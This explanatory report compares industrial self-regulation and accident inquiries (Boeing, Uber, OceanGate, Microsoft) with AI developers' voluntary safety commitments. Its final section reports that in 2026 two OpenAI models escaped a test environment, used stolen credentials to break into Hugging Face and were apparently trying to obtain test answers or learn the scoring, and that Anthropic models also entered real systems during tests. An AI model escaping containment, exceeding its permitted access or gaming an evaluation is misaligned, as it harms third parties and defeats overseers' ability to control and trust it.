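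The association eventually accepted that a gentle approach was not enough. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported on Lenox's research, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, independent certification became compulsory for all members in 2005. Barnett and King report that critical research contributed to a change of leadership, after which the association reportedly disciplined some members for lax behaviour.

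The results on pollution and accidents therefore describe the earlier, weaker form of Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes that lack independent certification, as this one did before 2002. Certification should make it harder for a member to sign the codes and ignore them. It will do less to reduce pollution if the certifier checks only that a company has procedures, since a company can follow its procedures and still release as much as before.

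In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King identifies three features of programmes that work. Outsiders, such as campaign groups or a government that may regulate, can discipline members. Somebody impartial checks whether members comply. Members also have a forum for negotiating new rules as conditions change. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, an early study of Responsible Care, similarly suggests that most companies may comply willingly only if somebody can force free riders to comply too.

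The kind of legal pressure also matters. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. These plants were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, but less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment.

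These two findings are compatible. Frequent inspections make broken promises easier to discover and give a company confidence that its rivals are under the same scrutiny. A company that promises to reform only because a regulator is about to punish it may lose interest once the threat has passed. Alternatively, the companies that promised without being threatened may have been more willing to begin with, in which case the threat itself did no harm. Either way, plants with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to keep their promises, so self-policing was least effective at the plants that most needed to change.

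## Accident inquiries at Boeing and at technology companies

Statistics on thousands of plants can show whether companies kept a promise, but rarely how managers came to drop a precaution. Accident investigators can often find out, because they can read internal emails and question the people who made the decisions. Their inquiries are the best evidence on how a company known for putting safety first can lose that norm. They also show what can happen when a company with the habits of the technology industry takes on work that can kill people.

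### How far to trust an inquiry

An inquiry starts from a failure and, as Perrow complained, investigators seldom look for organisations that had the same faults but no accident. Suppose 90 out of 100 companies press their staff to meet tight deadlines, and this pressure has no effect on accidents. Investigators would still find it at about nine in ten of the companies that had accidents. To learn whether it mattered, they would need to know how common it was among companies without accidents, and those companies have no reason to let anyone read their emails.

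Hindsight also makes accident inquiries hard to interpret, because a warning that came true stands out from the many that came to nothing. Congressional investigators received about 600,000 pages of records on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, and a search of that many pages would probably turn up alarming emails about any aircraft. The most reliable evidence is therefore what people measured, wrote or decided before the accident, along with physical facts such as a missing bolt. A general verdict of "inadequate safety culture" deserves less weight, because investigators reach it knowing that something went wrong.

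### Boeing's 737 MAX

In October 2018 a nearly new 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after take-off and killed 157. The fullest account of how Boeing designed the aircraft is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it is harsh on Boeing and the FAA, but it relies heavily on their own documents.

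In December 2010 Airbus launched a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to use up to 15 per cent less fuel. A month later the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, and preferred to build a new aircraft. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August Boeing had committed to new engines for the 737. An industry analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. The decision was not reckless in itself, since Airbus had also put new engines on an old design.

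The larger engines and their position on the aircraft made the 737 MAX less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily. On the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times while the pilots fought to pull the nose back up.

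The pilots did not know that MCAS existed. One of Boeing's main aims was to let existing 737 pilots move to the new model without simulator training. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 managers approved a version with more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the more powerful version, though the House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Downer credits much of airliners' reliability to their similarity to earlier models, but here the commercial value of that similarity gave Boeing a reason to play down a change.

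The FAA also relied on Boeing to check its own aircraft, delegating much of the certification work to Boeing employees who represent the agency while Boeing pays them. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

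In a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives, 39 per cent of those who replied felt "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show that pressure was unusual or growing without similar figures for other manufacturers or earlier years. But Boeing carried it out before the crashes, so hindsight did not affect the answers.

Several people at Boeing objected to particular decisions:

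| Year | Who objected | Concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | An engineer | The aircraft lacked a computed airspeed reading to compare with its measured airspeed | Managers refused, citing the cost and the risk that pilots would need simulator training |
| 2015 | One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing | The failure of one sensor might make MCAS misbehave | Boeing kept the single sensor |
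| 2016 | One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing | Pilots might not cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Boeing did not properly address the concern, and the representative did not tell the FAA |
| 2018 | Ed Pierson, a senior factory supervisor | The rush to produce aircraft was harming quality | Boeing continued to increase production |

Pierson wrote that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He later testified that he had told the head of the 737 programme that the military would stop production over such problems. By his account, the programme head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

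Some people blamed the airlines and their pilots, and better maintenance might have prevented the Lion Air crash. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and a mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair showed a different aircraft. The aircraft that crashed had developed the same fault the day before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the motor that was moving the tail. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned of it. But both pilots who died had more than 4,000 hours of experience on 737s, and an aircraft should not depend on an extra pilot being aboard to diagnose a fault.

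Between the two crashes, the FAA reviewed how it had certified MCAS. Its unfinished draft found that Boeing had broken no rules, although it noted doubtful assumptions about how pilots would react. Boeing had therefore complied with the law and still produced a dangerous aircraft. Safety norms can restrain a company in such cases, where the rules do not.

### How Boeing may have lost its norm

Many current and former employees told the House committee that Boeing changed after merging with its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997. They said that engineers had once led its decisions, but that costs and schedules gradually took priority. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas to be Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had intended Boeing to be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, more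 than four times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft.

This account is plausible but hard to test. The employees who contact a committee investigating a disaster are unlikely to be typical, and the merger came 21 years before the first crash. Slow drift of the kind Rasmussen described could explain the delay. Regulators around the world had already grounded another new Boeing airliner, the 787, in January 2013 after two battery fires. Investigators found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions and that FAA oversight was weak, as the committee later found with the 737 MAX.

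Boeing's losses make the crashes hard to explain in simple economic terms. By January 2020 the crashes had cost the company nearly $19 billion. At the usual US value of $10 million a life, the 346 deaths come to about $3.5 billion, so Boeing lost more than five times as much as this measure of the harm to its victims. In Savage's model, a company facing such a loss should be extremely careful. The most likely explanation is that Boeing's managers badly underestimated the probability of a crash.

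Managers also had personal reasons to keep to the schedule. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to mark the programme's milestones. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave its chief project engineer restricted shares to thank him for keeping to the schedule. Managers receive such rewards immediately, but the losses from a bad decision may come years later and fall mostly on shareholders.

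### The missing bolts

Boeing had another serious failure even after its $19 billion loss. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an exit that the airline did not need. A flight attendant and seven passengers suffered minor injuries.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US transport accidents, found that four bolts were missing from the door plug. According to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 to repair rivets but did not complete the required record. The plug was back in place the next day, when none of the specialists who were supposed to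 do such work was on duty. Without a record of the job, nobody inspected it. WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols in 737 Max door* reports that investigators never learned who had closed the plug. Even one of the bolts could have prevented the blowout.

This failure had a different cause from the crashes, which resulted mainly from design decisions such as Boeing's choice to make MCAS depend on one sensor. The bolts seem to have been left out unintentionally. Pierson had raised his concerns about quality at the same factory five years earlier, and his warnings fit the missing bolts better than they fit the crashes.

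The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its factory workers properly. It also criticised the FAA for not making Boeing fix a known and recurring problem with its records. Boeing had a voluntary safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, but in the two years before the accident it was inadequate and had no formal FAA oversight. Like the early version of Responsible Care, the system did not ensure that an outsider checked the results.

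After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing to making 38 of the aircraft a month, and it raised the limit to 42 only in October 2025. Such a limit makes quality directly profitable, because Boeing has to satisfy the regulator before it can sell more aircraft. Nuclear owners face similar pressure, because they lose money whenever a reactor stands idle. The FAA said it had "fundamentally changed" its oversight of Boeing and would keep up the pressure (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The NTSB still urged the FAA to assess Boeing's safety culture. Many of the NTSB's recommendations echoed a report that the Transportation Department's own inspector general had issued the year before.

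### Uber's crash in Tempe

Boeing had decades of experience in a dangerous industry. Uber began in 2009 as an app that matched drivers with passengers, and set up a division to develop self-driving cars in 2015. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

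| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detected Herzberg. The software went on to label her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software identified an imminent collision, then held back from braking for one second in case of a false alarm |
| 0.2 | The car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The human operator took the steering wheel |
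| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph |

Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside marked crossings. Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. When the one-second delay ended, the strongest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if doing so would only reduce the force of a collision.

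Uber knew that people crossed the road in such places. It trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company was relying on the operator to handle a hazard that its software could not.

That operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. For 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera recorded the operators, but managers seldom checked the footage unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year they had caught 18 operators breaking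 the rule against using phones.

Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency brakes whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. In simulations by Volvo, the standard brakes avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But when a British research organisation tested a standard car with a crash dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to make the two systems compatible. With some engineering work, it could have done this before the crash.

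The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and traced several contributing failures to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of such tests and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, probably while impaired by drugs. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

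Like BP's injury rates, Uber's accident record before Tempe mostly counted events that gave little information about the risk of a disaster, though it would have reassured most managers. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Only two involved an Uber car striking something, and both were minor.

The company stopped testing on public roads the day after the death and did not resume until December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. By then it had turned Volvo's automatic braking back on and changed the software to allow for people crossing anywhere. In a draft prepared for a Senate committee, the NTSB (2019) recognised these improvements but remained concerned about the safety culture of other developers. Those companies may have taken similar risks, but had received much less scrutiny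 because their testing had not killed anyone.

The self-driving industry's later record is mixed. Uber sold its self-driving division in December 2020. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has expanded its robotaxi service and publishes crash data. Its own researchers report far fewer injuries per mile than with human drivers. Companies with a background in software can evidently differ in safety as much as airlines do.

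### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, an American company, took paying passengers to see the wreck of the Titanic in the Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. Makers of passenger submersibles usually have an outside body certify their designs, but OceanGate did not do so for the Titan. The vessel imploded on a dive in June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive, who had designed it and was piloting it.

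The U.S. Coast Guard's two-year inquiry into the accident involving OceanGate's Titan submersible produced a report of more than 300 pages with 17 safety recommendations (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). According to Sea Technology's *USCG Report*, the main causes of the accident were inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. PortNews adds that OceanGate failed to investigate signs of structural trouble on earlier dives and stored the vessel in conditions that probably weakened it. The investigators also found a toxic workplace in which managers suppressed safety concerns.

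*Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) reports that Rush had received repeated warnings about the danger. In 2018 OceanGate dismissed its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, after he criticised the hull. These warnings are strong evidence because they came years before the accident and concerned the vessel that later failed. It is harder to know how much the signs of structural trouble should have alarmed the company at the time, since investigators examined them after the hull imploded.

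Like an airline pilot, Rush faced the same danger as his passengers, but this did not make him careful enough. Sharing a risk gives people a reason for caution only if they believe the risk is serious.

The Titan also shows the weakness of an industry custom that nobody enforces. Other submersible makers had good reason to worry that an accident would harm their reputations, but they could not make OceanGate seek certification. They had nothing like the insurer that gives nuclear owners a reason to stay in INPO. World Ports' *Coast Guard Investigation Reveals OceanGate Titan Tragedy Was Entirely “Preventable”* (2025) quotes Jason Neubauer, who chaired the inquiry, calling for stronger oversight and clear options for companies trying ideas that existing rules do not cover. The usual standards may fit a new design badly, but the company still needs someone independent to examine it, perhaps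 more than it would for a familiar design.

### Microsoft's security promise

Microsoft is one of the few software companies to have adopted a strict norm voluntarily. In 2000 it released Windows 2000 with a long list of known defects. In January 2002, after computer worms had spread through Microsoft's products, Bill Gates told staff in a memo on "trustworthy computing" to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. Microsoft then halted work on new Windows features for about two months while thousands of its staff took security training and searched the existing code for flaws.

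In 2023 hackers working for the Chinese government broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for its customers. They had obtained one of the company's signing keys, which let them forge the credentials that the email service accepted as proof of identity, as TechTarget explains. They reached accounts at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department, according to CIO Dive. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

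The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that the US government had set up to examine major cyberattacks, investigated the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2024), reproduces the board's summary, which called the intrusion preventable, blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors, and judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Microsoft's practices had given low priority to both security investment and rigorous risk management. The board recalled Gates's memo and concluded that Microsoft had drifted from it.

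The hackers had the resources of a state and might have broken into a careful company too. The board also didn't measure Microsoft's culture in 2002 and again in 2023, so its conclusion that the culture drifted is a judgement. But a customer discovered the break-in before Microsoft did, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft putting security first.

Economic theory suggests one reason the norm may have weakened. The worms of the early 2000s disrupted computers around the world, so customers could see that Microsoft's products were insecure. But customers can't easily see how well a company guards its signing keys. Moving email to a rival is also expensive for large organisations, even after a serious failure. Microsoft therefore had less to lose from neglecting security than to gain from new products that customers would notice.

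The promise of 2002 also depended almost entirely on Microsoft's own leaders. No group of rivals inspected the company or graded its security the way INPO inspects and grades nuclear plants. The review board urged Microsoft to publish a plan for reform, which would at least let outsiders compare its promises with what it did. In May 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security when it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had done in 2002. This time Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. In January 2025 the new US administration dismissed the members of the review board, one of the few outside bodies that had examined the company's culture.

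### Bringing newcomers into aviation

Companies developing new kinds of aircraft pose the same problem for aviation that Uber posed on the roads. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) warns that the habits which help a start-up develop a product may conflict with what it needs to do to get FAA approval. The committee behind the report does not expect newcomers to have a mature safety culture at first. It uses a ladder of five stages to describe how such a culture can develop:

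| Stage | How the company treats safety |
|---|---|
| Pathological | It has no real commitment to safety |
| Reactive | It responds to incidents, and managers tend to blame individuals |
| Bureaucratic | Managers control safety through procedures and statistics, but hear little from staff about what might go wrong |
| Proactive | Managers and staff look for hazards together and discuss near misses |
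| Generative | Safety is part of every decision, and people at every level resist complacency |

The ladder is a simplification, because departments within a company can be at different stages and a company can slip back to an earlier stage. Boeing's and Microsoft's experiences are consistent with this. The National Academies present the ladder as a way to think about improvement, not as a tool for predicting accidents.

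Their main suggestion is for the FAA to attach conditions to each stage of a newcomer's growth. Before testing its aircraft, a company might have to present sound safety policies and a working system for managing risk, and agree to share its safety data. It could then begin service, and later expand, only if its performance justified doing so. This would let the FAA set terms when a start-up most wants its approval. Arizona had given up much of that leverage by letting Uber test its cars there without applying first.

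The FAA could judge whether a company is serious about safety by checking, for example, whether its top safety official has enough seniority and access to its leaders, and whether managers' pay reflects their commitment to safety. Later, the agency could track missed audits, maintenance backlogs, staff turnover and how quickly the company corrects faults. Some of these checks would have exposed problems before the accidents described above. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, and Boeing rewarded its chief project engineer for keeping to the schedule.

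The FAA may struggle to apply the advice. Its researchers concluded that a full assessment of a company's safety culture would take too much time and expertise for routine inspections. In 2023, only 37 per cent of staff in the FAA's aviation safety office answered its survey, even after the office had changed it to encourage replies. The nuclear regulator's surveys typically get at least 70 per cent. Officials said the replies showed that staff felt free to speak up. In an earlier survey, which the House committee cited in 2020, 34 per cent of respondents named fear of retribution as a reason staff did not report safety issues. The office may have improved, but the people who felt least free to speak may have been the least likely to reply.

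The National Academies think it more practical for the FAA to judge a newcomer by its safety management system than to measure its culture directly. This works only if inspectors check what happens on the factory floor as well as the company's documents. Boeing already had a safety management system when the aircraft with the missing bolts left its factory.

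## The record of AI developers' voluntary commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House about how they would build and release their next models. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. No law required them to sign, and the White House set no penalty for breaking a promise and no procedure for checking. The companies said they would keep to the promises until regulation covered the same subjects. They agreed to:

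- test models for dangerous abilities, with help from outsiders;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- study AI's risks to society;
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

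Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released. A company could therefore release a slightly weaker model without violating the commitments.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each would also set limits on risk in advance, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk within those limits. In principle, this puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead with a model.

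In September 2023, Anthropic published a framework that required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

### Scores on the White House promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had done what it said. Two scorers worked independently and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and the whole group settled the rest.

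OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). The average was 53 per cent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the evidence closed, came last with 13 per cent. The results for individual parts of the promises are more revealing:

| Part of a promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
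| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk the promise names | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported its model's capabilities, which also advertises the model. Far fewer showed that they had taken steps that cost money or gave somebody the power to interfere. Members of Responsible Care were similarly selective.

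Protecting model weights had the lowest average score, 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but its other figures rule that out.) The low scores may be misleading, because a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to explain how. The highest average, 92 per cent for marking AI-generated sound and images, is misleadingly high because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and many of them earned the points without doing anything. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

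These scores measure what companies published, though only one of the eight promises was about publishing. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for fairly modest steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores can't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the same companies before they signed.

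The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the rest. The forum may have helped them, but they are also the large companies that were already training the most powerful models and had staff to write about it.

### Grades for safety as a whole

The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, grades companies on more than their promises to governments. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts examined nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports. One company each from the United States (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral)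 failed. The Future of Life Institute also published grades for each area:

| Area | Best grade | Companies with an F, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 |
| Current harms | B− | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 6 |

The companies do best at telling the public about their models and worst at "existential safety," which they describe as the most serious problem. Existential safety means having a credible plan for keeping control of AI that is more capable than people.

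The institute is not neutral, some of the experts campaign for stricter rules, and each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. Its grades therefore depend on judgement much more than the 30 questions do. Some of its findings are easier to check, including two that would each be a bad sign at a nuclear plant. The reviewers reported that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group, and that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which internal body could stop a launch against the wishes of its executives.

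The two exercises also share a limitation with most outside assessments of AI companies, which rely on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When a developer lets outsiders see more, it can usually influence when they look, what they examine and what they publish. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, spend two weeks inside each plant.

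The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's case is the best documented. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first framework committed it to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The promise affected its behaviour. In May 2025 the company switched on stricter protections against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic says it could do this alone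 and at reasonable cost.

On 24 February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

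Anthropic also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end. An airline regulator can wait for an investigation to finish because the same aircraft will still be in use.

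A third difficulty was that one company might be unable to put the safeguards for the highest levels in place on its own. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently achievable and would probably need government help. The US government, meanwhile, had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

In place of the old promise, the company made three that depend on what its rivals do:

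| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads with a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| One rival adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy as cheaply | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

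Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, although race models suggest that the pressure to cut corners is greatest when the race is close. OpenAI had already added a comparable clause to its framework in April 2025. Under that clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the danger.

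Anthropic kept or added some checks. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, let outside experts criticise the report in some circumstances, and pay for a yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures. The review does not cover results, which is the same gap left by a certificate that a chemical company has a management system.

The argument about a lone pause is serious, and it follows from the economics of precautions that rivals don't have to take. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected the burden of keeping it to become too great. Doing this openly is better than breaking the promise in secret later, but it means the promise bound the company only while that burden was acceptable. Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy by the end of May, and outsiders will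 struggle to hold a company to a policy that changes every month.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its word. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers cited the February decision and accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. However, Anthropic still had better grades from the Future of Life Institute than its competitors. Both judgements could be right if the standard across the industry is low.

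### Restraint that cost something

Anthropic has also limited a release that could have made it money. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) recounts how Anthropic revealed on 7 April 2026 that a new model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The company gave the preview version only to selected organisations, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. In June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

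Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales of Mythos. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, so it would probably have sold well. But Anthropic would also have suffered badly if its customers had used the model for a wave of break-ins, so caution was mostly in its own interest in this case.

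In its dispute with the US military, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The theory predicts this outcome for a company that accepts a limit alone, and Anthropic accepted the limit anyway. Nearly a thousand employees of OpenAI and Google urged their companies to refuse the same uses. The safety index's reviewers still criticised other parts of Anthropic's military work.

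### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking ability. The models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. The evaluation group METR later investigated and concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

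Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. A victim was also the first to notice the 2023 Microsoft break-in. Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had also entered real systems during tests, though those incidents were less serious.

Nuclear operators learned from Three Mile Island that an accident at any one of them could harm them all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to persuade AI companies that the same was true of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

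OpenAI's response was expensive. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms reports that OpenAI had halted a large training run. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. It also began to monitor its models much more closely, and estimated that this would add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

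OpenAI's framework classes the most dangerous models as "critical", and Nolan reports that the company had pledged to pause development of such models until it had better controls. On 7 August it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might be critical in its hacking ability. It then stopped some of the work but continued with smaller training runs and tests. Whether OpenAI kept its pledge depends on how one reads "pause" and "might", and no outsider had the authority to decide.

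In September, Anthropic revealed that it too had temporarily paused some advanced training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). These pauses show that a serious incident can make even fierce competitors slow down for a while. But they came after break-ins, as new aviation rules once came after crashes.

Investors gave the companies little reason to go further. Four leading developers endorsed a possible pause in mid-September, and markets around the world dipped the following Monday. Olson reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026) that investors were worried about what a slowdown in AI would do to economies. Anthropic was then preparing to raise $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, and it has since gone public. Mills writes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) that developers have to keep improving their models to justify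 such valuations and to stop customers from switching to cheaper models. Economists have measured whether airline crashes drive customers away, but it is too early to do the same for the break-ins.

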